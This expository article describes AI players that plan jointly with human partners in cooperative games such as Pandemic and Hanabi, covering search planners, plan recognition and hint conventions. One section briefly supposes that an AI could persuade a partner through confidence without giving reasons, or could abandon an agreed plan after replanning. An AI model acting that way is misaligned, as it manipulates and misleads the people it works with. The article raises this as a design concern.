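# How an AI player can explain a joint plan to human partners in cooperative board games and persuade them to follow it

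## Cooperative board games and the problem of a shared plan

In a cooperative board game, all players win or lose together against the game itself. A shuffled deck or a roll of the dice creates setbacks, which the players must contain while they work towards a common goal. Doing well usually takes a joint plan, a sequence of moves over one or more turns that gives parts to more than one player. For example, one player might fetch a card that another uses a turn later. A computer program can work out such plans, but when it plays with people it moves only its own piece, so its plan fails unless the others know their parts and choose to carry them out.

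Sfikas and Liapis (2020), in *Collaborative Agent Gameplay in the Pandemic Board Game*, describe the design patterns that recur in these games. Players have specialised roles and little time, chance keeps adding complications, and they must keep choosing between containing the present danger and making progress towards a win. In Forbidden Island, for example, the board's tiles sink one after another, and the players must decide whether to save them or go after the artefacts they need. Pandemic, which Matt Leacock designed and Z-Man Games published in 2008, is among the most popular cooperative games. In the *Crisis Management Training Manual* (2018), the rulebook of the tenth-anniversary edition, Leacock recalls that he felt terrible after beating his partner in a negotiation game and wanted a game they could win together.

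### Pandemic

The board is a map of 48 cities, twelve in each of four colours, with lines between neighbouring cities. Each colour stands for a disease, and cubes on a city show how badly it is infected. The players win by discovering cures for all four diseases. They lose if eight outbreaks occur, if they have to place a cube and none of that colour remains, or if the deck of player cards runs out.

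On each turn a player takes up to four actions, draws two player cards, and then turns over infection cards. Most player cards name a city and bear its colour. Moving along a line to the next city takes one action, as does treating a disease, which removes one cube from the player's city. Once the team has cured that disease, one treat action removes all the cubes of its colour from the city. A player discovers a cure by discarding five cards of one colour at a research station. Collecting five by luck is slow at two cards a turn, so players pass cards to each other. This is awkward because both players must be in the city named on the card.

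Two roles make this easier. The Scientist needs only four cards for a cure. The Researcher may give any city card to a player in her city, even if the card doesn't match that city.

Each infection card adds a cube to the city it names. A city holds at most three cubes of a colour. If a fourth would be added, an outbreak occurs instead, and every neighbouring city gets a cube, which can set off further outbreaks. Used infection cards go to a discard pile. The player deck also contains four to six epidemic cards, depending on the chosen difficulty. Whoever draws one puts three cubes on the city named by the bottom card of the infection deck, then shuffles the infection discards and places them back on top, so recently infected cities are the next to be infected again. Players know which cities are on those cards but not their order, so they can estimate the danger but can't be sure which city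 will be infected next.

Players may talk as much as they like. The *Crisis Management Training Manual* encourages them to "freely give each other advice", but the player whose turn it is decides what to do, and both players must agree before a card changes hands. One of its worked examples shows a small joint plan, in which George tells Anna that he holds the Chennai card and offers it to her if she can get there. She flies in, takes the card and, as the Scientist, cures a disease with her four black cards. An AI player under these rules is in George's position, since it can propose any plan but cannot move Anna's pawn.

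### Hanabi

Much of the research on programs that cooperate with people instead uses Hanabi, a card game that Antoine Bauza designed in 2010. Two to five players together build five fireworks, one in each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card, or plays one. A hint must truthfully point out every card of one colour or one number in one partner's hand, and it uses one of the team's eight information tokens. The team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a colour. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three fuse tokens, and the game is lost when none remain. Otherwise, the score is the sum of the highest cards reached in the five colours, up to 25.

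Because players have so few words available, they give them extra meaning. If Ben points to one card in Carla's hand and calls it red, he has literally told her only its colour, but she may conclude that he wants her to play it at once, since he probably wouldn't have used a token otherwise. A shared understanding of what a move or hint means beyond its literal content is called a convention, and it works only if both players have it.

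*Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity* (Canaan, Menzel and colleagues, 2018) lists Pandemic among the games with unconstrained communication and Hanabi among those that constrain it. Canaan and colleagues argue that free discussion lessens the need to model a partner's mind, because the players can coordinate by talking. That holds for people, who can already talk to each other, but for teams of humans and AI players, they considered designing a means of communication as expressive as human talk an open problem. They also observed that people often talk more about goals, and how those goals depend on each other, than about single actions. Language models have since removed part of the difficulty, because a program can now read a description of a Pandemic board and write about it in ordinary sentences, but this ability doesn't settle which sentences would help a partner.

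The games also differ in what the players do not know. In Hanabi, it is mainly their own cards, which their partners could tell them if the rules allowed it. In Pandemic, players can tell each other what they hold, and the main unknown is the order of the decks, which nobody knows. Results from Hanabi therefore apply most directly to how partners infer intentions from sparse signals, and less to conversations in which a puzzled partner can ask why.

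### Atlanta or Madrid

A small position in Pandemic illustrates most of the difficulty of sharing a plan. The AI plays the Scientist and is in Atlanta, which has the only research station on the board. It holds three blue cards, one short of a cure. Its human partner plays the Researcher and is in Washington with one blue card and four actions available. Madrid has three blue cubes. The game has no event cards (special cards that players can use out of turn), a simplification that Sfikas and Liapis also made.

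She could move to Atlanta and hand over her card, which takes two actions, then use her other two to return through Washington to New York. The AI would then hold four blue cards and cure blue with the first action of its next turn. On her following turn, she could move from New York to Madrid and clear all three cubes with a single treat action.

Or she could go through New York to Madrid now and spend her last two actions removing two of the three cubes. Madrid would be out of immediate danger, but her card would be across the Atlantic from Atlanta. Carrying it there and handing it over would take her whole next turn, so the cure would come at least a full round later.

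She cannot do both. After she hands over the card in Atlanta, she has two actions left and Madrid is three moves away. She cannot fly straight there either, because that requires discarding the Madrid card, which is blue, and she will have given away her only blue card.

The AI proposes that she come to Atlanta. The plan's weakness is that it leaves Madrid at three cubes through two rounds of infection cards, one at the end of her turn and one at the end of the AI's. If Madrid is drawn in either round, the outbreak adds a blue cube to each of London, Paris, New York, São Paulo and Algiers. The likelihood of this depends on where the Madrid infection card is. If it is in the discard pile, Madrid is safe unless someone draws an epidemic. Players draw their cards before they infect cities, so an epidemic could return the Madrid card to the deck and the city could be infected in the same turn.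 If an earlier epidemic has already returned the card to the top of the deck, Madrid could be drawn at the end of her turn even without another epidemic.

To understand the two-action plan, she has to know how many blue cards the AI holds, that a Scientist needs only four to find a cure, that her own role lets her pass a card that does not match Atlanta, and that the cure will let players clear Madrid in few actions. She also needs some idea of where the Madrid card is. Without this information, the proposal looks like a request to abandon a city on the edge of an outbreak.

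People build plans like this aloud. Berland and Lee (2011), in *Collaborative Strategic Board Games as a Site for Distributed Computational Thinking*, recorded three groups of first-year undergraduates who had never played Pandemic. One player counted off a turn action by action, lost count, and started again. The second version left out a treatment that the first had included, and ended with the player flying to a teammate and handing over a card for the teammate to use at the start of the next turn. Berland and Lee also describe players sliding a pawn around the board and announcing what they would do at each stop, without letting go of the pawn, which would have committed them to the move. From this sort of talk, a human partner learns not only the final proposal but also which alternative the speaker dropped and what it would have required, and she can interrupt while the plan is still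 forming.

### Explaining the plan and convincing people to follow it

A program that plays every seat needs none of this. Sfikas and Liapis (2021), in *Playing Against the Board*, built one for Pandemic that searches for good sequences of turns by an evolutionary method. It is a single controller, meaning one program that decides the moves of every player on the team, so whatever it decides for the Researcher, the Researcher does. (Their 2021 description also gives the Researcher a different power from the published one: she may pass a card from a distance if the recipient is in the city that the card names. The Atlanta position uses the published rule.)

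Sfikas and Liapis defend the single controller partly on the ground that human teams play in much the same way, planning everyone's moves and then carrying out the plan. The undergraduates' talk supports the claim that teams plan everyone's moves. It is less certain that they then carry out the plan, because people with a common goal still disagree about how to reach it. Duncan and Berland (2012), in *Uncovering Play Through Collaboration and Computation In Tabletop Gaming*, changed the rules of Pandemic so that the players jointly controlled one extra pawn. On that pawn's turns, the players stopped asking each other about the rules, and a larger share of their talk went to arguing over strategy. The evidence is limited to two games with five players in total. The shared pawn also had no owner to settle an argument, whereas in the ordinary game the player whose turn it is has the last word.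 The study still shows that a shared goal does not by itself produce agreement on a plan.

In the discussion section of their 2021 paper, Sfikas and Liapis briefly discuss teams of people and AI players. They write that the main challenge would be to design an interface through which the AI can explain its plan and "convince the human players to follow it (and vice versa)". They did not build such an interface but suggest it as future work.

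The sentence joins two tasks, explaining and convincing, and an AI can do either without the other. Explaining is giving information so that a partner understands what the plan is and why the AI chose it, while convincing changes what she decides to do. An AI could convince the Researcher to come to Atlanta by sounding confident, without giving any reasons. It could also explain the plan perfectly, and she might still decide to go to Madrid instead.

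The words in brackets also require the AI to understand the Researcher's proposal and be open to following it, since she may know something that the program has weighed badly, or may simply have the better plan. *Interpolative Decoding* (Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model in roughly this situation. In a two-player game of Pandemic, the model had to choose between a city its partner suggested and a different one indicated by a threat report. Yeh and colleagues blended two instructions, one stressing social relations and the other tactics, and varied the balance over eight settings, with twelve scenarios at each. As the balance moved towards tactics, the model followed its partner's suggestion less often (a rank correlation of −0.94). This is a warning to designers that how readily an AI partner gives way can depend on a setting unrelated to the quality of the human's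 suggestion.

### Four ways a joint plan can fail

A persuasive AI can do harm when its plan is bad. Suppose the team has already had seven outbreaks, one more would lose the game, and an epidemic has just put the Madrid card back on top of the infection deck with a few others. If the AI persuades its partner to go to Atlanta, the team's survival depends on the order of those cards. Left to decide for herself, the partner might well have gone to Madrid.

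The partner may not understand a good plan. If the AI tells the Researcher only to come to Atlanta, she might arrive but keep her card because she has forgotten that her role exempts her from the matching rule. Or she might add her one blue card to the AI's three, remember that a cure takes five, and decide that the trip is pointless. Each error concerns one rule, and one sentence would correct it.

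A human partner may also understand the plan and reject it. She might know exactly what the AI would do with her card but still go to Madrid instead of handing it over, because she fears the outbreak more than the AI's estimate warrants or because she is tired of being told where to go. She may be right to refuse. The AI can't tell from her move alone whether she misunderstood the plan or disagreed with it, but it could find out by asking what she expects to happen if she hands over the card. If it never asks, it is liable to repeat its explanation to someone who already understood it and disagrees.

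Or she accepts the plan, hands over the card, walks back to New York, and draws an epidemic. The Madrid card goes back on top of the deck and is drawn at once, and now there are new blue cubes in five more cities. This setback doesn't make the plan a bad one if the odds were good when the two of them agreed on it. But she has to rethink her next move, and how well she does that depends on what she understood from the explanation. If she knows that the cure was meant to make every blue city take fewer actions to clear, she can work out where to go next, but if she only heard an instruction to come to Atlanta, she has to wait for another.

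## Computing a plan when one player is human

No program can examine every continuation of a game of Pandemic. Sauma Chacón (2020), in *Improving Cooperation Between Human and Computer Players Through Plan Recognition*, estimates that each action multiplies the number of possible positions by about seven. At that rate, one turn of four actions has about 2,400 continuations and two turns have nearly six million, even without counting the possible card draws. A planner has to ignore most of these, and the shortcuts it uses affect which reasons it can give its partner for the plan.

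Sfikas and Liapis's planner moves every pawn on the team. Sauma Chacón's plays as only one team member, and one version also tries to infer its human partner's goal.

### Planning the whole team's turns

Sfikas and Liapis use a rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm, which plans a fixed number of turns ahead, carries out only the beginning of the plan, and then plans again from the new position. It improves each plan by making random changes and keeping those that raise the plan's score.

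The program chooses among macro-actions instead of single actions. A macro-action is a route to a city followed by a useful action there, such as treating a disease, discovering a cure, building a research station or passing on a card. It can also end with the player waiting for a teammate who is due to exchange a card. The program finds the shortest route and considers only macro-actions that the player can finish in the current turn.

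Some routes use up city cards, which the team also needs for cures. To decide which cards it can spare, the program measures how close the team is to each cure. For each colour, it divides the number of cards each player holds by the number that player needs for a cure, and the highest result is the team's readiness. A Scientist with three blue cards gives blue a readiness of 3/4, and a fourth card raises it to 1. The program spends a card on travel only if this doesn't lower the team's readiness.

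The first version of a plan comes from a script with fixed priorities. Each player does the first of these that is possible: discover a cure, treat a city that has three cubes, exchange a card or wait to exchange one, build a research station, treat a city with two cubes or one, or just walk. In the Atlanta position, the script would send the Researcher to Madrid, so the handover could enter the plan only through a random change.

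To make such a change, called a mutation, the program picks a macro-action in one player's turn and deletes it and the rest of that turn. It simulates the game up to the gap and then repairs the plan. A second script, with its priorities in random order, chooses the first replacement, and the original script chooses any remaining actions. The program keeps the new plan if it scores better than the old one. In most of the experiments, the program repeated this process 100 times before each decision.

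The score comes from simulated games. The simulator shuffles the cards whose order the players don't know, but it keeps what they do know about the decks. For example, if an epidemic has returned a group of cities to the top of the infection deck, the simulator keeps those cities on top but shuffles their order each time. The remaining epidemics also stay spread through the player deck, as the rules require. Because the cards differ between simulations, part of a plan can become impossible. A player who is due to treat London may find no cubes there and waste the action.

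At the end of the last planned turn, the program scores the position in two ways and averages the results. One score measures closeness to winning, using the team's readiness for each cure and a bonus for cures it has already found. The other measures distance from losing by taking the number of cubes left in the supply for the scarcest colour and dividing it by 24, the number each colour starts with. If the team has already won, the position scores 1, and if it has lost, the position keeps only a tenth of its score. The plan's value is the average score over all its simulations.

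Sfikas and Liapis tested the two kinds of score separately before combining them. A planner that scored only discovered cures played recklessly, and its lost games lasted 14.3 turns on average. Lost games lasted 21.3 turns when the planner scored only the cube supply, but planners of this cautious kind won no more often than the script. A planner using the best mixture of the two scores won 29.3% of the test games, compared with 8.3% for the script alone.

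The combined score does not record where the cubes are. Three cubes in one city count the same as single cubes in three cities, although only the city with three cubes is one card away from an outbreak. An outbreak affects a plan's value only if it happens in a simulation and either loses the game or reduces the supply of the scarcest colour. The program can therefore rank a plan higher because it protects a city, but it does not store that reason. To give the reason to a partner, it would need extra code that goes back through the simulations and counts the outbreaks.

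### How often the team wins

Sfikas and Liapis developed the planner on ten starting positions, all with four players and four epidemic cards, the easy setting. They had the script play 10,000 random deals, kept the thousand it won most often, and chose ten that represented the range within that thousand. On these ten, the planner won 40.6% of its games when it planned three player turns ahead and ran ten simulations per plan. It won about 38% when it planned four or five turns ahead, and less when it planned further.

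Three turns was the best horizon only for that amount of computing. With 80 simulations per plan, five turns did best, at 47%. The highest figure on the ten positions was 52.6%, which took 200 rounds of mutation and 80 simulations per plan. Each decision then took about three seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, compared with about half a second for the settings that used less computing, a difference a human partner would hardly notice.

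On random deals, with random roles and turn order, the version that had won 40.6% won 19.7% of easy four-player games. In hard games, which have six epidemic cards, it won 6% with two players, 4% with three and 1% with four. The figures for random deals are the ones that matter to a human partner, who can't ask for one of the thousand easiest. The planner didn't necessarily choose badly in every game it lost, because some deals may be unwinnable however well the team plays. Nobody has measured how many deals are unwinnable.

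### From a plan for the team to a proposal

Sfikas writes in *Playing with AI*, a short account for general readers, that agents like this one can play alongside people in digital versions of board games. When one player is human, however, the program can only predict her part of the plan, and it bases that prediction solely on which move would be good for the team.

Card exchanges are the hardest moves to plan when one player is human. Sfikas and Liapis found that the planner won 34.9% of its test games when each mutation changed every player's turn, but 19.5% when each mutation changed one turn. They suggest that some moves help only if two turns fit together. If one player goes to a city and waits with a card, and the next player's turn still takes him somewhere else, the first player has wasted her actions. The planner can change both turns when it controls both players, but it can't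 change a human partner's turn.

In their 2020 experiments, Sfikas and Liapis found that the planner made almost twice as many card exchanges as the script, which they describe as the main difference between the two strategies. The planner therefore makes more use of the moves that most need a willing partner.

A planner for a mixed team could allow for the chance that the human partner refuses her part. The planner of Sfikas and Liapis in effect sets that chance at zero. Suppose that a plan with a handover is worth 0.60 if the partner comes and 0.45 if she doesn't, while a plan that needs nothing from her is worth 0.52. The handover is the better choice only if the probability that she comes is above (0.52 − 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.45), or about 47%. An explanation that made her more likely to come could therefore change which plan is best, as well as whether she follows it.

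The AI would also have to keep its agreements. After each decision, the program discards the rest of its plan and begins a new search from the script, so it might ask a partner to meet it in Atlanta and then leave the city after the next search. Sfikas and Liapis suggest starting the next search from the existing plan when a player is already on the way to share a card. With a human partner, the program would also need to consider the harm of breaking an agreement, because she may have used her own turn on it, though new cards will sometimes justify breaking one.

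The length of the plan limits what the AI can promise. In a four-player game, a three-turn plan ends before the AI moves again, so the AI could tell its teammates what it wants from the next two players but not what it will do with a card that one of them brings. In a two-player game, three turns cover the AI's move, the partner's reply and the AI's next move, which is enough for a simple handover and cure.

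The AI also cannot quote the plan's value as a chance of winning, because a value of 0.6 averages scores for readiness and cube supply with the results of the occasional simulation that ends in a win or loss. It could more usefully tell a partner, for example, the share of simulations in which a particular city had an outbreak. Ten simulations are too few for this, since a danger with a one-in-ten chance would be absent from all ten about 35% of the time. The program could choose a plan at the usual speed and then run several hundred more simulations on that plan and its main alternative before speaking.

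Sfikas and Liapis recognised in 2020 that predicting the human player would be a separate problem from explaining the strategy to her. They proposed modelling human players from their past moves or as recognisable types, such as the altruist and the egoist, but their own planner does neither. Sauma Chacón's agent is a first attempt at predicting the human player.

### Playing for a cure or for survival

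Sauma Chacón developed his agent for his master's thesis at the University of Costa Rica and, with his adviser Markus Eger, published the planner as PAIndemic. The planner uses A* ("A star"), a standard search method. A* scores each position it could explore next by adding the number of actions already taken to an estimate of how many remain, then continues from the position with the lowest total.

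The agent searches for a plan that achieves one of two goals. If a player has enough cards for a cure, or is one card short and a teammate could hand it over, the goal is to discover the cure. Otherwise, the goal is to survive the next two turns. The search stops after 3,500 positions, or about ten seconds, because people dislike waiting for a computer to move.

The estimate combines the number of cures still to find, the cubes on the board, the cards that players are missing or have discarded, and several distances. Sauma Chacón set the weights by testing many combinations, and one undiscovered cure ended up counting as much as 40 cubes. The agent first searches for plans that reach the goal as if no new cards would appear. It then simulates the possible draws for each plan and prefers the one with the best average outcome. If the team is one outbreak from defeat, for instance, this step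 can make the agent treat a city instead of passing a card towards a cure.

This design would suit explanation better. The agent has an explicit goal, so it could say that it is trying to discover a cure, whereas the evolutionary planner has only a score. It also keeps its plan until new information arrives, for example when someone draws cards or a city becomes infected, so a plan it announced at the start of its turn would usually last until the turn ended. It still could not easily explain why it chose one plan over a similar one, because that choice depends on a weighted sum that few players would find meaningful.

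Searching more than one action ahead makes a large difference. Sauma Chacón also tested a player that used the same estimate but looked only one action ahead. It won 2.27% of easy two-player games, while the full planner won 34.27% with a copy of itself as its partner. A player that moved at random never won.

### Working out the partner's goal

The basic agent assumes its partner is pursuing the same goal. The second version uses plan recognition, which means inferring a player's goal and likely next moves from the moves already made. Sauma Chacón follows an approach by Ramirez and Geffner that turns recognition into a planning problem. The agent goes back to the position at the start of its partner's last turn and runs its own planner twice, once for each goal. It then checks which plan more closely matches what the partner did.

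The agent compares moves by their purpose and ignores some of the detail, so treating a red cube counts the same as treating a blue one. If the partner discovered a cure during the turn, the agent considers only what she did afterwards, because she must have been working towards a new goal by then. Once the agent has inferred a goal for her, it assumes she will keep pursuing it and plans its own moves around that.

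Suppose the partner holds three red cards, walks past two infected cities and stops beside a teammate who has a fourth. The search for a cure would probably produce a similar route, while the search for survival would probably produce moves that treat the two cities, so the agent would conclude that she wants the cure. But a beginner might make the same moves because she had overlooked the infections. The method can't recognize mistakes or any goal other than these two. It also assumes that a person with a given goal would act much as the program would.

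Sauma Chacón ran 3,000 games for each combination of players and epidemic cards, with copies of one agent in all the seats. The share of games won on the easy and hard settings was as follows:

| Players | Epidemic cards | Without recognition | With recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 (easy) | 34.27% | 34.00% |
| 3 | 4 (easy) | 21.73% | 18.07% |
| 4 | 4 (easy) | 15.60% | 12.07% |
| 2 | 6 (hard) | 5.67% | 5.40% |
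| 3 | 6 (hard) | 2.53% | 2.27% |
| 4 | 6 (hard) | 1.70% | 1.37% |

Recognition made no real difference with two players and lowered the win rate in easy games with three or four. The two-player result is unsurprising, because an agent that assumes its partner thinks as it does is already right when the partner is a copy of itself. Sauma Chacón suggests that in larger groups the inferred goal goes out of date, because two or three other turns pass before the same player moves again, and by then she has new cards and faces a different board. An agent that can talk could ask her whether she still intends to go for the cure.

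These results don't show which planner is stronger. Both teams removed the event cards, which makes the game harder because the player deck runs out sooner and the players lose some powerful moves. But the roles differed. Sauma Chacón included the Quarantine Specialist, who prevents outbreaks in and around her city, while Sfikas and Liapis included the Operations Expert, who builds research stations without spending a card. Roles greatly affect the win rate. In easy two-player games, Sauma Chacón's planner won 49.50% of games with the Scientist and the Medic but 12.36% with the Quarantine Specialist and the Medic, neither of whom has a special ability that helps find cures.

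### The 2020 study with people

Sauma Chacón ran the game online for four weeks in June and July 2020 and invited people through social media to play with one of the two agents. He assigned the agents at random and did not tell players which one they had. In all, 116 people played 187 games. About two-thirds had played Pandemic ten times or fewer, and more than a third had never played it.

The main comparison uses each person's first game. The 51 people with the basic agent won 25.49% of these games and found 2.49 cures on average, while the 65 with the recognition agent won 27.69% and found 2.72. The difference in cures was not statistically significant, and the difference in wins is small for a sample of this size. A rough 95% interval for the effect of recognition on the win rate runs from 14 percentage points worse to 18 points better. The study therefore can't rule out either a large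 benefit from recognition or some harm.

People who played again did better. In second and later games, the win rates were 41.02% with the basic agent and 40.63% with the agent that used recognition. Sauma Chacón points out that both rates are higher than the agents' results with copies of themselves. But that comparison overstates how well the mixed teams did, because the online games used only two pairs of roles, the Medic with either the Scientist or the Researcher. With copies of itself, the basic agent won 49.50% and 29.98% of games with those pairs, or about 40% if the pairs are equally common. The mixed teams started well below that rate and roughly matched it in later games. Practice probably explains part of the improvement, though people who enjoyed the game or played it well may also have been more likely to return.

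After the game, 77 people answered at least part of a survey about how well the agent played, how often they understood what it was trying to do, and how often it helped them with their own plans. Neither agent's ratings were significantly higher on any of the three questions, but a second test found a significant difference in how the answers about understanding were distributed. With the recognition agent, more people chose the least favourable answer and fewer chose the most favourable, but more chose moderately favourable ones.

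In the abstract of his thesis, Sauma Chacón concludes from this that recognition made the agent easier to understand, but in the closing chapter he writes that he could not establish whether the difference was positive or negative. The closing chapter is right, because a change in the spread of answers doesn't show that understanding improved. There is also no obvious reason to expect an improvement, since recognition helps the agent interpret the person but gives the person no new information about the agent.

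Ratings of the agent's skill correlated closely with ratings of its helpfulness (0.69 for the basic agent and 0.76 for the recognition agent), but less with people's understanding of what it was doing (0.44 and 0.15). People could apparently consider an agent a good player without understanding its actions, as long as it seemed to help them.

Two games with the basic agent suggest what its human partners counted as help. Sauma Chacón read the logs of the best- and worst-rated games among people who already knew Pandemic. The pair won the lowest-rated game, but the agent had travelled from London to New York, treated a disease and gone back to London, apparently to pass the time until it drew a useful card. It had also given its partner yellow cards when her hand was full, which forced her to discard others. In the highest-rated game, the agent played the Medic and wiped out two diseases,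 but the pair lost because both players had spent so many blue cards on travel that they could no longer cure the last one.

These are single games, and the reasons behind the ratings are Sauma Chacón's reading of the logs. Still, they suggest that a partner judges an agent partly by whether she can see the point of its moves. In the low-rated game, the agent had no means of communication, so she could not ask about the trip to New York or propose a better use of the agent's turn. The agent could not have told her that it was waiting for a card, or warned her to make room in her hand before it passed her any. Both agents in the study were silent, so the results show how well people do by watching moves alone, but not how much an explanation would have helped.

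### How good the plans are now

The best available win rates for complete games of Pandemic date from 2020 and 2021, and searches found no newer figures for planners or language models. The published planners lose most of their games even on the easy setting, so an experienced partner will often have good reason to question their advice. Sauma Chacón considers his own agents less skilled than humans, but neither he nor Sfikas and Liapis had teams of people play the same restricted version, so the size of the gap is unknown.

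A common test would make such comparisons easier. *Design and Implementation of TAG* (Gaina, Balla and colleagues, 2020) describes a free software framework for research on tabletop games, including Pandemic. The framework gets each player's moves from that player's agent and hides from the agent any information the player couldn't see. Researchers could therefore use it to have different agents play together, which would be closer to play with a human than having a single controller play for everyone.

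Programs can probably do better than the old figures. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes an expert-level agent for Slay the Spire 2, another card game that depends heavily on luck. The agent learned by playing many simulated games, and it wins more often than other programs trained for the same game. For comparison, human players who uploaded their single-player runs on a high difficulty setting won between 14.8% and 19.9% of them, depending on the character. Similar training might well produce a much stronger Pandemic player, but it would not by itself produce a good partner, because an agent that plays alone never has to predict or persuade anyone.

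Researchers have used language models in Pandemic mostly to model human players or to discuss moves as partners. Yeh and colleagues, who ran the experiment on following a partner's suggestion, also tried to predict one person's choices over 25 turns. A simple planner proposed candidate turns, and a small language model compared them two at a time. This is another form of the plan recognition problem, with the language model in place of a fixed list of goals.

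The predictions were poor. With five candidates, the best setting had an average perplexity (a measure of uncertainty) of 4.84, where an even guess would score 5. The order of the two candidates in a comparison also seemed to affect the model's choice about half of the time. The models had 4 and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the data came from one player, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest models could do. Yeh and colleagues did not report how often their system won.

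*Benchmarking Language Agents on Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Game Worlds* tested teams of language models in a long survival game with exploration, crafting, trading and combat. The players had different specialities and could communicate. Each team consisted of copies of one model, with no training for the task, and the 13 models averaged about 6% of the maximum reward. That world is much larger than Pandemic's board and the models had no planner, so a language model that explains plans from a separate search program could do far better. But the result is a reason to test the plans themselves, since a model can fluently describe a weak joint plan.

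## Conveying intentions through the hints Hanabi allows

Sauma Chacón's Pandemic agents were silent, but an agent in Hanabi can give hints. It can't tell its partner to play a card or explain why she should, and in a two-player game it has at most ten hints to choose from. To get an instruction across, it has to find a hint that will lead her to the right conclusion.

### Osawa's agents

*Estimation of Own State by Opponent's Behavior in Cooperative Game Hanabi* (Osawa, 2015) compared several programs for the two-player game. One of them, which later papers call Outer State, became a common baseline. It follows a fixed list of rules. It plays a card it can identify as playable or, if there is none, discards one it can identify as useless. Otherwise, if its partner holds a playable card, it tells her that card's colour or number. If she doesn't, it tells her something new about a random card.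 When the team has no hint tokens left, it discards at random instead of giving a hint.

Outer State takes every hint literally. Osawa's other main agent, Self-Recognition, also looks for the reason behind its partner's last move. It lists every hand it could be holding, works out what it would have done in its partner's place for each one, and rules out the hands that would have led to a different move. If one identity for a card appears more than 2.5 times as often as the next most common among the remaining hands, the agent treats the card as known.

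Suppose nobody has played a card yet and the partner points to the agent's rightmost card and calls it green. An agent using the Outer State strategy learns only the colour. With Self-Recognition, the agent infers that its partner would have been more likely to give this hint if the card were a green 1, which is playable, than if it were another green card, so it plays the card.

Osawa simulated 100 games with each strategy. Random play averaged 2.20 points, and agents that could see their own cards averaged 24.6. Pairs of Outer State agents averaged 14.53 and pairs of Self-Recognition agents 15.85, so looking for a purpose in the partner's last move added about 1.3 points. But Self-Recognition assumes, like Sauma Chacón's plan recognition, that the partner reasons as the agent does, which is doubtful for a person.

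A later study by Osawa's group, *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk*, tried the method on twelve students who had never played Hanabi. The agent guessed its own cards correctly 63% of the time. In 17 of the 23 usable games, at least half of the cards it played on such guesses were playable. In those games, the students rated it friendlier, wiser and more considerate of their actions than an agent that never guessed, though the scores did not differ significantly. Across all the games, the two agents' ratings were closer. Because the researchers picked out the successful games afterwards, the result mainly shows that people like an agent that guesses right.

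### A code for five players

A team that can agree on a code before the game can do far better. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox, De Silva and colleagues, 2015) takes its code from a puzzle about hats. Five people each wear a red or a blue hat and can see every hat but their own. They guess their own colours aloud, one after another. They agree that the first to guess will say "blue" if she sees an odd number of blue hats and "red" if she sees an even number. Her own guess is right only half the time, but each of the others can work out their own colour by counting the blue hats on the other three and comparing that count with her answer.

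In the Hanabi version, a player's whole hand is the hat, and its "colour" is a number from 0 to 7 that stands for a recommended move. In a five-player game, each player holds four cards. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" one of the same four. The player giving the hint works out the number for each of the four hands she can see, adds the numbers up, and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. She can send any of the eight possible remainders because she can give either a number hint or a colour hint to any one of four people, which makes eight kinds of hint.

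Suppose the four hands are worth 0, 4, 0 and 2. They add up to 6, which in this code is a colour hint to the third player on the hint-giver's left. Everyone hears the hint. The player whose hand is worth 2 can see that the other three hands add up to 4, so she subtracts 4 from 6, gets 2, and plays her third card. The hint-giver has used one token to give four separate instructions, whichever colour the hint named.

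Across a million simulated games, this code averaged 23.00 points. A more elaborate code, which identifies cards instead of recommending moves, averaged 24.68 and reached the perfect 25 in about three-quarters of games. Players who cheated by looking at their own cards averaged only slightly higher, at 24.87.

Cox and colleagues believe people could learn the simpler code "with just a little practice", but they consider the stronger one hard to use in a real game. Either would fail with a partner who had not learned it. A stranger who hears that her second card is blue will think about that card, when the hint meant that she should play her third. Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, also point out that the code needs five players, because the number of cards in a hand must equal the number of partners. With only two players,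 a hint can inform only one partner.

### Relevance and clarity

People can find extra meaning in what others tell them without learning a code. In a 1975 essay, the philosopher H. P. Grice described four maxims that people follow in conversation and expect others to follow. Speakers should be truthful (quality), give as much information as the other person needs and no more (quantity), say what is relevant (relation), and be clear and unambiguous (manner). In his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Markus Eger gives the example of telling someone standing by a window that it is hot in here. The remark is about the temperature, but the listener assumes that it has a point and opens the window.

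Hanabi players reason in the same way. In an example from Walton-Rivers and colleagues, a player holds a red 1 and a blue 1. The team has already played the other red 1, and the remaining stacks are empty. Her partner could point to both cards by saying "ones", but he says "blue" instead. She can infer that the blue card is playable, because he would be unlikely to mention it otherwise. She can also infer that she holds another 1 that is not playable, because "ones" would otherwise have been the obvious hint.

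Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017), in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, built an agent around two of Grice's maxims. It follows the maxim of relation by giving a hint only if its partner can do something useful with it right away, and the maxim of manner by avoiding hints that the partner could easily misread. In earlier planning research, R. M. Young had used the maxim of quantity to shorten descriptions of plans.

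Outer State breaks both. If its partner has four red cards and none is playable, it may tell her about all four, because this hint gives a lot of information for one token. A program that plays only when it is certain can store the information for later, but a person is likely to wonder why she is hearing about her red cards now, conclude that one is playable, and play it.

### How the intentional agent chooses a hint

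Eger and colleagues' agent considers its actions in the same order as Outer State, except that it gives a hint only if it has a good one and otherwise discards the card whose loss it expects to do the least harm. The two agents differ mainly in how they pick the hint.

The AI player first decides what it wants its partner to do with each card in her hand. She should play playable cards and discard useless ones. She may discard an expendable card, meaning one with another copy still available, and should keep everything else.

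Then it simulates every legal hint. For each of the partner's cards, it stores a table of the 25 combinations of colour and number, with a count of how many copies of each she has not yet accounted for. A hint rules out some of these combinations. The agent predicts that she will act only on the cards the hint points to. It predicts that she will play such a card if it could be playable given what she now knows, discard it if it can't be playable but could be expendable, and keep it otherwise.

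Finally, the agent compares the predictions with its intentions. It rejects a hint if she might play a card that she isn't supposed to play, or discard one that she is supposed to play or keep. Each remaining hint gets 3 points for each card she would correctly play, 2 for each useless card she would discard, and 1 for each expendable card she would discard. The agent gives the hint with the highest total, if that total is above zero.

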